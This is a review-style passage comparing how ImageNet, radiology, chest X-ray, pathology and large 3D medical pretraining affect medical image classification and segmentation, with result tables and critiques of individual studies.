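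The fine-tuned models still made similar predictions. Juodelyte and colleagues measured how often two models were both right or both wrong about an image. If two models each have an accuracy of 90% and their mistakes are independent, this happens for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. On all seven datasets, the fine-tuned models agreed more often, on average, than they would have if their mistakes were independent. The source dataset clearly shaped the features but had much less influence on which patients the model got wrong. Shared mistakes might come from images that are hard for any model, or from misleading cues that both models learned from the target data.

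### Newer tests on CT, MRI and X-ray images

The October 2026 comparison by Kršul and colleagues added RadiologyNET, their own group's radiology collection. They fine-tuned five convolutional networks on three tasks. Pretraining on ImageNet gave the best mean F1-score in 12 of the 15 network-task pairs, and RadiologyNET did in the other three. This result is more convincing because the researchers had an interest in their own dataset doing well.

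All three of RadiologyNET's wins came on chest CT, the smallest target dataset and the one most similar to RadiologyNET, which is mostly CT. The table gives mean F1-scores on that task. RadImageNet weights exist for only three of the networks.

| Network | Weights (approx.) | From scratch | ImageNet | RadiologyNET | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5 million | 0.125 | 0.665 | 0.855 | – |
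| DenseNet121 | 8 million | 0.787 | 0.861 | 0.913 | 0.170 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 million | 0.296 | 0.906 | 0.919 | – |
| InceptionV3 | 24 million | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.838 | 0.328 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 0.516 | 0.913 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

The three smallest networks did better when pretrained on RadiologyNET, and the two largest did better with ImageNet. Kršul and colleagues suggest that a small network has less capacity to adapt general features, so it benefits more from pretraining on images similar to those in the target task. The results fit this explanation, but they come from five networks and about 190 test images. Only MobileNetV3-Large showed a large difference between the two datasets, and its results varied widely across ImageNet runs.

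On the larger brain MRI dataset, ImageNet and RadiologyNET differed by less than one point for four of the five networks. ImageNet had a clearer lead on bone fractures, where neither medical collection contains many similar X-rays. Its accuracy was between 88% and 91%, compared with 85% to 87% for RadiologyNET. (About 82% of those images show no fracture, so even a model that never reported one would be right that often.)

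RadImageNet's DenseNet121, which failed in nine of ten runs on brain MRI, did worse than training from scratch on all three tasks, a case of negative transfer. This may be because the single learning rate used for every model did not suit these weights, or because the published weights have a fault. Distance between the pretraining and target images cannot be the main reason, since half of RadImageNet is MRI and its ResNet-50 scored 0.974 on the same brain MRI images.

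That failure also casts doubt on the results of *General vs Domain-Specific CNNs* (Abedini, Rahimi and Vaziri, 2025), which compared the same RadImageNet DenseNet121 with two newer ImageNet networks on brain MRI. The DenseNet121 reached 68% accuracy, against 85% for EfficientNetV2-S (about 21 million weights) and 93% for ConvNeXt-Tiny (about 29 million). The networks differed in design and size as well as pretraining source, so the 25-point gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny is weak evidence about the value of pretraining on medical images.

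*Are General-Purpose Vision Models All We Need for 2D Medical Image Segmentation?* (Borst and Kounev, 2026) compares networks designed for medical images with networks designed for photographs. All but one of the eleven networks started from ImageNet weights, so the results are evidence about architecture, not pretraining sources. The best photograph design, with 51 million weights, had an average Dice score of 91.0, and the best medical design, with 60 million, had 90.5.

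### Fifteen sources and eleven targets

The outcome of the RadImageNet dispute depended on learning rates, so a fair test should tune them for every source. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* did this with ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. The sources were ImageNet, RadImageNet, 12 smaller medical datasets and a mixture of those 12 that excluded the target dataset. The researchers fine-tuned on only 100 images per class and searched over learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size. The whole study took more than 20,000 training runs.

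ImageNet gave the best AUC on seven of the eleven targets. These are the results for the six on which the sources differed most or a mixture of medical images came first:

| Target | ImageNet | RadImageNet | Mixed medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal cross-sections (OCT) | 0.926 | 0.969 | 0.952 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-rays | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.864 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
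| Breast ultrasound | 0.885 | 0.835 | 0.853 |
| Skin lesions | 0.895 | 0.874 | 0.883 |
| Kidney cells | 0.845 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

On the other five targets, all three sources scored above 0.95 and were within 0.01 of each other.

The four wins for medical sources have different explanations. Two were on CT images of abdominal organs, where the best sources showed the same collection of scans from another angle. Even with this near-perfect match, they beat ImageNet by less than 0.01. The win on pneumonia was only 0.001. The only large gain, more than 4 points on OCT, came from pretraining on RadImageNet, which contains no OCT. Pretraining on chest X-rays or abdominal CT also beat ImageNet on OCT. These sources may help because they share greyscale texture with OCT, but the study did not test this.

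Some sources close to the target also transferred worse than ImageNet. Networks pretrained on chest X-rays whose labels included pneumonia scored 0.933 on the pneumonia X-rays, about 5 points below ImageNet. On breast ultrasound, ImageNet beat RadImageNet by 5 points, although ultrasound makes up more than a quarter of RadImageNet. The target images came from a collection of 780 on which Mei and colleagues had found a 4-point advantage for RadImageNet, but Juodelyte and colleagues also found ImageNet ahead on it with fully fine-tuned networks.

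### Can a score predict the best source?

Fine-tuning every candidate model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have designed transferability scores, which estimate in advance how well a pretrained model will do on a target dataset once fine-tuned. One of the simplest, LEEP (Log Expected Empirical Prediction), measures how well the pretraining labels a model assigns to clinical images predict the clinical labels, even if the two sets of labels seem unrelated.

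Suppose a source model has two labels, zebra and leopard. A hospital runs two diseased scans and two healthy ones through it. The model gives the diseased scans zebra probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the healthy ones 0.3 and 0.1. These sum to 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from the diseased scans, so the probability of disease given "zebra" is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 for "leopard".

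These values turn the source model into a crude disease classifier. For the first scan, the probability of disease is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The four scans get probabilities of 0.74, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.74 for their correct labels. LEEP is the average logarithm of these probabilities,

LEEP = (1/n) · Σᵢ log( Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · s_z(xᵢ) ),

where s_z(xᵢ) is the probability that the source model gives label z for image xᵢ, and P(yᵢ | z) is how strongly that label implies the correct clinical one. Here the score is about −0.39. A source model that gave every scan 0.5 for each label would score −0.69, and a perfect match would score 0.

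The study with 15 sources tested its own new score and six existing ones, including LEEP. It compared each predicted ranking of sources with the true ranking, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top places. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. LEEP's τ ranged from 0.18 to 0.56 across the eleven targets, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on.

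LEEP measures only how useful the model's outputs are before training. The new score multiplies a similar measure of the features by an estimate of how easily the network can change. To get this estimate, the researchers ran one backward pass on target images and divided the size of the gradient in the second convolutional layer by its size in the first. The new score had the highest τ on eight targets, but its τ ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Its overall advantage over LEEP and three of the other scores was not statistically significant.

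The scores did worse at choosing among nine network designs that had all been pretrained on ImageNet. Five of the seven, including LEEP and the new score, mostly ranked the networks in the wrong order. Features that looked less suitable tended to give better results, so the researchers had to reverse the predictions to get mostly positive correlations. On some targets the best and worst networks differed by less than 0.01 in AUC, so there was little to predict. A team with a few plausible sources would do better to fine-tune from each.

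### A large retinal model against smaller general ones

Model size is again a problem when comparing finished models. RETFound has 303 million weights, about 11 times as many as the compact ImageNet networks in the benchmark by Isztl and colleagues. For each task, the table compares the most accurate version of RETFound with the most accurate compact network, which is ConvNeXtV2-tiny (28.6 million weights) for OCT and SwinV2-tiny (27.6 million) for the other tasks. Each cell gives RETFound's score first.

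| Task | Accuracy | AUC | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy grades | 71.2% / 69.6% | 0.932 / 0.920 | 0.700 / 0.702 |
| Glaucoma | 92.6% / 93.2% | 0.983 / 0.981 | 0.867 / 0.848 |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 99.1% / 99.2% | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.991 / 0.992 |
| Eight classes on OCT | 97.3% / 98.0% | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.973 / 0.980 |

Isztl and colleagues conclude that RETFound is worth the extra computation only for grading diabetic retinopathy, where it was 1.5 points more accurate. That conclusion depends on using accuracy as the measure. By F1-score, which here gives rare grades the same weight as common ones, the compact network was slightly ahead on retinopathy and RETFound was ahead on glaucoma. The difference in accuracy on macular oedema amounts to about one image. With a single run per model, it is safest to conclude that the two kinds of model were about equally good on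 all four tasks.

When two networks perform equally well, the smaller one is the better choice for a hospital because it is cheaper to fine-tune and run. The result is less clear as a comparison of retinal images with photographs, because RETFound also has a different architecture and was pretrained without labels. Its size may also have helped or hindered it on datasets like these. The general model closest to it in method was a DINOv2 transformer with 86.6 million weights. It reached 68.7% on retinopathy, 2.4 points below the version of RETFound pretrained by the DINOv2 method, but that version is 3.5 times as large.

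### Chest X-ray models have a clearer advantage

Medical pretraining looks stronger in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, late 2025), which compares eight pretrained transformers on two balanced chest X-ray datasets. One had 4,758 X-rays with or without a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the other had 5,000 with or without an enlarged heart. Each cell gives the AUC with a linear probe on the frozen model, then the AUC after fine-tuning.

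| Model | Pretraining images | Weights | Pneumothorax | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | Chest X-rays | 195 million | 0.964 → 0.965 | 0.939 → 0.940 |
| CheXagent | Chest X-rays | 316 million | 0.954 → 0.958 | 0.940 → 0.939 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 86.6 million | 0.915 → 0.924 | 0.922 → 0.929 |
| MedImageInsight | Many medical types | 360 million | 0.958 → 0.959 | 0.945 → 0.937 |
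| MedSigLIP | Many medical types | 428 million | 0.913 → 0.916 | 0.932 → 0.933 |
| BiomedCLIP | Many medical types | 195 million | 0.877 → 0.879 | 0.892 → 0.908 |
| DINOv2 | Web photographs | 86.6 million | 0.870 → 0.869 | 0.842 → 0.872 |
| SigLIP2 | Web images with text | 428 million | 0.871 → 0.895 | 0.866 → 0.919 |

Every medical model beat both general ones when frozen. Model size does not explain this, because RAD-DINO is as large as DINOv2, and MedSigLIP is as large as SigLIP2. RAD-DINO led DINOv2 by 4.5 points on pneumothorax and 8.0 on enlarged hearts, and MedSigLIP led SigLIP2 by 4.2 and 6.6. RAD-DINO's higher image resolution, 518 × 518 pixels against 224 × 224 for DINOv2, may account for part of its lead. Resolution cannot explain MedSigLIP's lead, because its images were slightly smaller than SigLIP2's.

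Fine-tuning reduced MedSigLIP's lead to 2.1 and 1.4 points. The lead might have shrunk further with stronger fine-tuning, since Li and colleagues updated the pretrained layers at a learning rate of 0.0000001, a hundredth of the already low rate in the RadImageNet replication. RAD-DINO kept a lead of more than 5 points on both tasks. The medical models also varied widely. BiomedCLIP, pretrained on figures from scientific papers, barely beat the general models on pneumothorax and fell behind SigLIP2 after fine-tuning.

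The pneumothorax scores need some caution. CheXagent's pretraining data included that dataset. The images also contain a shortcut, because 74% of those with a pneumothorax showed a chest tube, the drain used to treat it, compared with 11% of the others. A rule that checked only for a tube would have an AUC of about 0.81. The frozen MedImageInsight model detected 97% of small pneumothoraces when a tube was present, but no frozen model did better than guessing on small ones without a tube. Fine-tuning raised MedImageInsight to 72% on those cases and Ark+ to 59%, so medical pretraining had not enabled the models to recognise the disease reliably.

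The advantage largely disappeared when models had to draw outlines. SegFormer, a transformer with 64 million weights that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, had a Dice score of 0.478 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.476 for the best pretrained model. For the heart, both scored 0.961.

Krones's results for ViT-small (about 22 million weights) support the classification result, since self-supervised pretraining on chest X-rays gave a slightly higher AUC than ImageNet weights. In Cherti and Jitsev's older experiments, pretraining on labelled X-rays rarely beat ImageNet-21k. The newer models may do better because they were trained on richer signals than a short list of shared diagnoses, but no study here tested this by changing the pretraining method while keeping the X-rays and the network the same.

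### Chest X-rays as a source for dental X-rays

The benefit of chest X-ray pretraining may not extend to X-rays of other body parts. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (September 2026) tested this on 5,300 dental X-rays from 3,243 patients, classifying each tooth as healthy, decayed, crowned or root-filled. The researchers used DenseNet121, which has about 8 million weights, for both pretraining sources and kept each patient's images in the same fold.

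The version pretrained on ImageNet had a mean F1-score of 0.979, and the version pretrained on chest X-rays had 0.937. The 95% intervals, ±0.004 and ±0.019, do not overlap. Even MobileNetV2, a much smaller network pretrained on ImageNet, reached 0.972. Photographs may resemble these dental images more than chest X-rays do in the features that matter for this task, because a tooth fills the frame and has sharp edges, and crowns and fillings appear as bright, well-defined shapes.

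The training method probably widened the gap. The researchers trained the new output layer first and then updated only the last block of the network, so most of the features learned from chest X-rays stayed the same. Full fine-tuning could have adapted more of them to images of teeth.

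## On which medical images do features from photographs fail?

Features from photographs fall short most clearly on microscope slides of tissue, where models pretrained on slides beat general models by wide margins. Full fine-tuning is rarely practical for these images because a single slide can contain billions of pixels. General models have also scored poorly on electron microscopy and on PET scans, which show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, but those comparisons were less fair.

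### Where DINOv3 did well and badly

In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the general model DINOv3 on an unusually wide range of medical images. They tested three sizes of the model, with about 22, 86 and 300 million weights. In every task, they kept the pretrained network frozen and trained only a small module on top, such as a linear probe or a decoder that draws outlines. For three-dimensional scans, they ran DINOv3 on each slice separately and combined the results.

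The table compares the best DINOv3 size on each task with the best competing model. Dice and IoU scores run from 0 to 100. IoU is the overlap of two outlines divided by the total area they cover. In the alignment tasks, the model matches up two images of the same beating heart.

| Images and task | Measure | DINOv3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | AUC | 0.787 | 0.777 |
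| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUC | 0.871 | 0.883 |
| Chest CT, 18 findings | AUC | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Capsule endoscopy, 11 classes | Accuracy | 77.7% | 99.3% |
| Keyhole surgery, 7 phases | Accuracy | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| Surgical instruments, outlines | IoU | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Endoscopy, 5 kinds of disease | Dice | 73.6 | 88.0 |
| CT and MRI, 10 outlining tasks | Dice | 73.7 | 81.4 |
| Heart ultrasound, alignment | Dice | 84.3 | 85.9 |
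| Heart MRI, alignment | Dice | 75.9 | 75.7 |
| Lymph node slides, cancer | AUC | 0.840 | 0.965 |
| Head and neck PET/CT, tumours | Dice | 40.1 | 55.9 |
| Whole-body PET/CT, tumours | Dice | 14.5 | 62.5 |
| Electron microscopy, neurons | Error (lower is better) | 1.78 | 0.57 |

(For the ten CT and MRI tasks, Liu and colleagues print an average of 71.3, but the individual scores average 73.7.)

DINOv3 did best relative to other models on chest images and surgical instruments. On chest X-rays it was about level with BiomedCLIP, a broad medical model that was also frozen. On chest CT it beat CT-CLIP, which was pretrained on only about 50,000 samples. It outlined surgical instruments very well when they were treated as a single class, but its IoU fell to 64 when it had to tell seven kinds apart, compared with 82 for a competitor that was given a box around each instrument.

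DINOv3 did no better on the lymph node slides than an older ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, despite having been pretrained on over a thousand times as many photographs. The ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.842, while the small DINOv3 reached 0.840 and the medium one 0.805. DINOv3 also trailed the pathology models at predicting four molecular markers and spread to the lymph nodes from the breast biopsies of 1,058 patients.

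### Is fine texture the reason?

Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 learned mainly from photographs of objects, so its features respond to structures and shapes. Such features would suit X-rays, CT and endoscopy, where disease often changes the shape of a structure. Pathologists reading tissue slides depend more on fine texture and the arrangement of cells. In electron microscopy, a model must trace very thin boundaries between neurons, and PET shows metabolic activity instead of anatomy.

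They call this explanation a hypothesis, and none of their experiments tests it. Their direct evidence is a set of visualisations of DINOv3's features on a few images. A proper test might separately blur the texture and distort the shapes in an image, then measure which change lowers the model's performance more.

Some of their endoscopy scores do fit the idea. The small DINOv3 beat every competitor on polyps, which are distinct lumps, with a Dice score of 93.9. For "suspicious" areas, which may differ only slightly from the surrounding lining, no DINOv3 model scored above 44, while the best competitor reached 83. But the whole dataset had only 380 images, and the classes differ in more than shape.

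The design of the test may explain much of the failure on electron microscopy. DINOv3 produces one set of features for each block of 16 × 16 pixels, but the membrane between two neurons is only a few pixels wide. The competing networks were designed for this task and fully trained on it. Liu and colleagues describe every DINOv3 model as ten times worse, but the largest had between three and five times the error of the best competitor. The largest also had less than half the error of the smallest DINOv3 on all five datasets. If the problem were that photographs lack the necessary texture, a larger model pretrained on the same photographs would probably not improve so much.

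The PET results are also hard to interpret. All ten competitors were fully trained on combined PET and CT scans. With CT alone, every DINOv3 model had a Dice score of zero, and some marked no tumour at all, which could reflect a failure in training the decoder as much as poor features. With both scans, the small DINOv3 scored 40.1 on head and neck tumours, better than one competitor and about level with two others. Liu and colleagues argue that its features do not isolate tumours in PET images, yet they write in a figure caption that a simple threshold on the features can do so.

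The comparison on slides was much fairer. Every model was frozen, and the same method combined each model's features. The medium DINOv3 is also about the same size as CONCH, a pathology model with 90 million weights trained on captioned images. CONCH reached an AUC of 0.961, almost 16 points higher than the medium DINOv3.

### How a model processes a whole slide

At a typical resolution of 0.26 micrometres per pixel, a piece of tissue 1.5 centimetres square produces an image about 57,700 pixels on each side, or 3.3 billion pixels in total. No standard network can process such an image at once, so software separates the tissue from the empty glass and cuts it into square tiles, often 224 pixels wide. This slide would yield about 66,000 tiles, or 16,600 at half the magnification. Biopsies are smaller, and the breast biopsies in the DINOv3 benchmark averaged 968 tiles each.

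A frozen model converts each tile of a slide into a list of features (1,024 numbers for the pathology model UNI). Pooling then combines these lists into one for the whole slide. Mean pooling takes their average, which can hide a small tumour. If 10 tiles out of 10,000 contain cancer, they have only 0.1% of the weight in the average.

Attention pooling lets the important tiles count for more. A small network gives tile i a score sᵢ based on its features hᵢ. The tile's weight aᵢ and the slide's features z are then

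aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  z = Σᵢ aᵢ · hᵢ.

If each of the 10 cancer tiles scores 8 and every other tile scores 0, the cancer tiles receive 75% of the weight. A final layer turns z into a diagnosis. The scoring network and the final layer learn together from the diagnosis of the whole slide, so nobody has to mark where the cancer is.

Most studies leave the pretrained model frozen because processing this many tiles takes so long. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that extracting features from about 4,000 slides with one large pathology model takes 514 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly eight minutes per slide. With a frozen model, a team does this once and stores the features. Fine-tuning requires processing the tiles again in every pass, plus extra computation to update the weights. Because the pretrained features are usually left unchanged, their quality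 matters more for slides than for X-rays.

### Pathology models against general models

*THUNDER* benchmarks 23 models on 16 datasets of single tiles, so pooling does not affect the scores. Comparing two of its models, UNI and the large DINOv2, comes close to isolating the effect of the pretraining data, because both have about 300 million weights and were trained with the DINOv2 method. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million photographs, and UNI on more than 100 million tiles cut from about 100,000 slides, according to *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025). The scores below are averages over the datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

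| Test | DINOv2 (photographs) | UNI (tissue slides) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the labels of the most similar tiles (F1) | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Linear probe (F1) | 75.3 | 81.3 | 6.0 |
| 16 labelled tiles per class (F1) | 59.2 | 76.4 | 17.2 |
| Outlining cells and tissue (Dice) | 59.6 | 67.8 | 8.2 |

UNI's lead most likely comes from its pretraining images, although DINOv2 was also distilled from a larger model, which may have helped it. The lead was largest with few labels and smallest with a linear probe, which can use the full training set to make up for less suitable features. But specialised pretraining did not always produce a large lead. Phikon-v2, another pathology model of the same size, was pretrained on about 460 million tiles and scored 76.5 with a linear probe, only 1.2 points above DINOv2.

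A general model can still do very well on tissue if developers adapt its weights. *Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv3 Pretrained on Natural Images* (Balezo, Bourgade and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to tell normal from abnormal cell division. A linear probe on a frozen large DINOv3 had a balanced accuracy of 0.534, where guessing gives 0.5. The team then fine-tuned a bigger DINOv3 with LoRA, training 1.3 million parameters on about 16,400 labelled cells. This model reached 0.949 in cross-validation and won the competition with 0.908 on 12 types of tumour.

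The two DINOv3 models differed in size, and the better one also benefited from heavy augmentation that imitated different stains, so LoRA may not account for the whole improvement. Balezo and colleagues also did not adapt a pathology model in the same way for comparison. The result still shows that a general model can be usable even when its frozen features are poor. Adapting the model was practical here because each input was a small crop centred on a single cell rather than a whole slide.

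### Do more slides make a better pathology model?

Developers have trained models on far more slides since UNI. They used over 350,000 for its successor, UNI2-h. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) reports 3.1 million slides and about 1.7 billion tiles for Virchow2, and over a million slides for H-optimus-1, which has 1.1 billion weights.

This growth brought only a small benefit in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower gullet that can lead to cancer. *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett’s esophagus pathology* (Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 frozen pathology models with a frozen, shortened ImageNet ResNet-50, using attention pooling and four magnifications. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing four diagnoses and for detecting cancer.

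| Model | Weights | Pretraining images | Four diagnoses | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 3.1 million slides | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Virchow | 632 million | 1.5 million slides | 0.901 | 0.898 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 500,000 slides | 0.899 | 0.901 |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | 350,000 slides | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| UNI | 303 million | 100,000 slides | 0.896 | 0.899 |
| Kaiko ViT-S16 | 22 million | 29,000 slides | 0.892 | 0.903 |
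| ResNet-50 | 8.5 million | 1.3 million photographs | 0.811 | 0.836 |

The smallest pathology model here beat the ResNet-50 by 8 points on the four diagnoses and 7 on cancer. Increasing the number of slides from 29,000 to 3.1 million added less than a point on the four diagnoses and nothing on cancer, which is well within the variation between test splits.

*THUNDER* separates the pathology models somewhat more. UNI2-h had the best linear-probe score, 83.9, 2.6 points above UNI. But Midnight, trained on only about 12,000 slides, scored 82.9, slightly more than Virchow2's 82.7. In *DaX*, however, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained on more slides generally had higher average scores over 161 slide-level tasks, with many exceptions. Their own model, which started from DINOv3 weights instead of random ones and was trained on 104,569 slides, had the highest average.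 They designed both the model and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The best model also depends on the task. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* that Virchow2 did best on standard classification and CONCH did best on harder predictions. As the number of training patients fell, all the models they tested lost accuracy at a similar rate, so pathology pretraining did not remove the need for labelled slides.

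Some information may barely be visible in the tissue. *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection* tested models on clusters of immune cells in tumours. The pathology models beat an ImageNet ResNet-50 when the labels came from what pathologists could see, but performed poorly when the labels came from gene activity.

### Which Barrett's diagnoses stay hard?

The Barrett's study used 3,528 slides from 790 patients at 21 German centres. Barrett's tissue can develop dysplasia, a precancerous change in its cells, before it becomes cancer, and doctors use the grade of dysplasia to decide on treatment and the timing of the next check. Kazemi and colleagues averaged the predictions of the five models that agreed best with the pathologists. This is how often the combined model recognised each diagnosis:

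| Diagnosis | Slides | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue | 1,455 | 79.9% |
| Barrett's without dysplasia | 1,697 | 83.8% |
| Barrett's with dysplasia | 145 | 51.9% |
| Cancer | 231 | 63.1% |

Dysplasia was the hardest diagnosis. Maier (2026) notes in the commentary *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus* that the combined model classed about a quarter of the dysplastic slides as Barrett's without dysplasia, which could delay a patient's next check, and a fifth as cancer. When classifying slides only as cancer or not cancer, the model found 73.1% of the cancers. Its accuracy was 95.9%, but a model that never reported cancer would have scored about 93.5%.

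Combining five models did little to improve the recognition of dysplasia. CONCH alone recognised 62.7% of the dysplastic slides, more than the combined model did. But each test split had only about 15 such slides, so a difference of 11 points is fewer than two slides per split.

More pretraining may not solve the problem. Expert pathologists often disagree about dysplasia, so some of the reference labels are uncertain. The models' predictions also matched one another more closely than they matched the pathologists' labels, which suggests that the errors come largely from the slides, the labels or the shortage of examples rather than from any one pretraining collection. An unusual tissue fixative may also have lowered the scores, since the pathology models were probably trained on tissue preserved in formalin.

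Although the patients came from 21 centres, this was an in-distribution test. A single laboratory in Munich processed all the tissue and scanned it with one type of scanner, and the researchers divided the patients at random. The study therefore doesn't measure how well the models would perform on slides prepared elsewhere.

### Pathology models also learn which hospital a slide came from

Laboratories cut and stain tissue differently, and scanners reproduce colour differently. These differences leave a recognisable pattern in the image, and self-supervised learning does not train a model to ignore it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten public pathology models and found that their features predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue and cancer.

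The signature also affected diagnosis. When a classifier built on these features got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled those of other cancers from the same hospital. If one hospital supplied most of the training examples of a rare tumour, a classifier could learn to associate that hospital's stain with the tumour, much as models can use chest tubes as a shortcut on X-rays.

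De Jong and colleagues also introduced a robustness index, which is high if tiles with similar features tend to share a biological class, and low if they tend to share only a hospital. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark around this index in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, balancing the datasets so that the hospital would not reveal the class. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 hospitals, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). In the version of their paper published in June 2026, Kömen and colleagues report robustness problems in all 20 pathology models they tested. A linear probe could identify the hospital for most tiles from any model's features.

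Narrower pretraining doesn't necessarily help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) tested prostate cancer models on slides they had not trained on. HistoEncoder, a model specialised in prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy, at 59.7%, but its features also encoded the most information specific to individual slides. Models with larger pretraining sets did not consistently do better on new slides.

Pathology models can keep their advantage at new hospitals despite these signatures. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on one set of lymph node slides and tested them on 324 slides from other hospitals. UNI's AUC was 0.932, down from 0.965 on the original source, but still 8 points above the ImageNet ResNet-50. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, also found that pathology models beat conventional networks, but even the best lost 6–10% of their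 accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training set recovered much of the loss.

Developers can also reduce the signature in the pretrained model itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that further training of ten pathology models raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Their accuracy on other tasks also improved, so diagnosis apparently did not depend on the hospital information.

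## Does wide pretraining help with three-dimensional scans?

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, and a network that processes the whole stack cannot directly use weights learned from photographs. Researchers who outline organs and tumours in such scans have therefore often trained from scratch, usually with nnU-Net, a method that configures a network for each dataset. In September 2026, a model pretrained on 2.1 million scans from all over the body beat nnU-Net by an average of 1.9 Dice points. The gain was larger when labelled scans were scarce, but the same pretraining made one network worse at classification.

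### Why photograph weights don't fit

A 3 × 3 filter from a photograph model has nine weights per input channel. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter needs 27, and the 18 that apply to neighbouring slices cannot be learned from photographs. Volumes also take far more computation. A vision transformer splits a photograph 224 pixels wide into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Scans are made of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, and a cube 192 voxels wide splits into 13,824 blocks of 8 × 8 × 8. Because a transformer relates every patch to every other, the number of pairs rises from about 38,000 to 191 million.

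Unlike a pixel in a photograph, a voxel has a fixed physical size, and it is often longer in one direction than in the others. Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, collected millions of routine brain scans. The median MRI scan was 224 voxels wide but 36 slices deep, and the median CT scan had 40 slices. They converted every scan to a spacing of 1 × 1 × 4 millimetres. At that spacing, a 3 × 3 × 3 filter covers 3 millimetres in each direction within a slice but 12 millimetres across slices.

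The field of view varies too. One scan shows a knee and another the whole body, so no crop size suits both. If a network takes 192 slices and the scan has 40, almost four-fifths of the input is padding.

Developers can avoid these problems by taking a model pretrained on photographs and running it on each slice separately. Liu and colleagues did this with DINOv3, while MedDINOv3 was first trained further on medical slices. Because it processes one slice at a time, such a model cannot follow a blood vessel or tumour from one slice to the next.

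### Why nnU-Net was hard to beat

nnU-Net uses a standard design called a U-Net. An encoder shrinks the scan in stages, so that each later feature summarises a larger region, and a decoder enlarges the result back to full size. Direct connections between the two carry over the fine detail that the decoder needs to draw an accurate edge.

Isensee, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *nnU-Net*, left this design almost unchanged and automated the choices around it. They entered it in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest with ten tasks that differed in organ, scan type and dataset size. The rules allowed no manual adjustment between datasets. When they submitted their paper, nnU-Net had the highest mean Dice score for every structure in the seven first-phase tasks, except one part of the brain tumours.

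The software sets the crop size, filter sizes, number of stages and where to shrink the scan, based on the dataset's voxel spacing and dimensions. For voxels of 1 × 1 × 4 millimetres, a suitable network first halves the resolution only within each slice, giving 2 × 2 × 4 and then 4 × 4 × 4 millimetres. It can then shrink all three directions together. Halving every direction five times would reduce 40 slices to about one.

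Segmentation also gives a network trained from scratch a lot to learn from, because an outline labels every voxel, and a scan of 224 × 224 × 40 has about 2 million. nnU-Net's standard training schedule is long, with 1,000 epochs of 250 updates each, so pretraining cannot improve the final result just by speeding up the early stages.

Weak comparisons have been a recurring problem in this field. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) called for more rigorous validation of new three-dimensional methods. It also introduced ResEnc-L, the larger nnU-Net network used for the 2026 result.

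### How masked autoencoding works on a scan

In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two networks for the Human Radiome Project, which is led by the German cancer research centre that developed nnU-Net. One is a convolutional network based on ResEnc-L, with 102 million weights, and the other is a vision transformer with 674 million.

They gathered 3.27 million image series and kept 2.16 million volumes, of which 72% were MRI, 27% CT and 2% PET. Most of the rejected series were time-resolved or diffusion scans, had fewer than ten slices in some direction, or showed implausible anatomy. They also removed 88,000 volumes that overlapped with test datasets. The scans came from 125 sources, but three German institutions supplied 61% of them, and the six largest sources supplied 83%.

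Both networks learned by masked autoencoding. For the transformer, each training step works like this:

1. The software takes a cube of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels from a scan and divides it into 13,824 blocks.
2. It hides 80% of the blocks at random, leaving about 2,765.
3. The encoder turns the visible blocks into features.
4. A small decoder uses these features to predict the voxel values in the hidden blocks.
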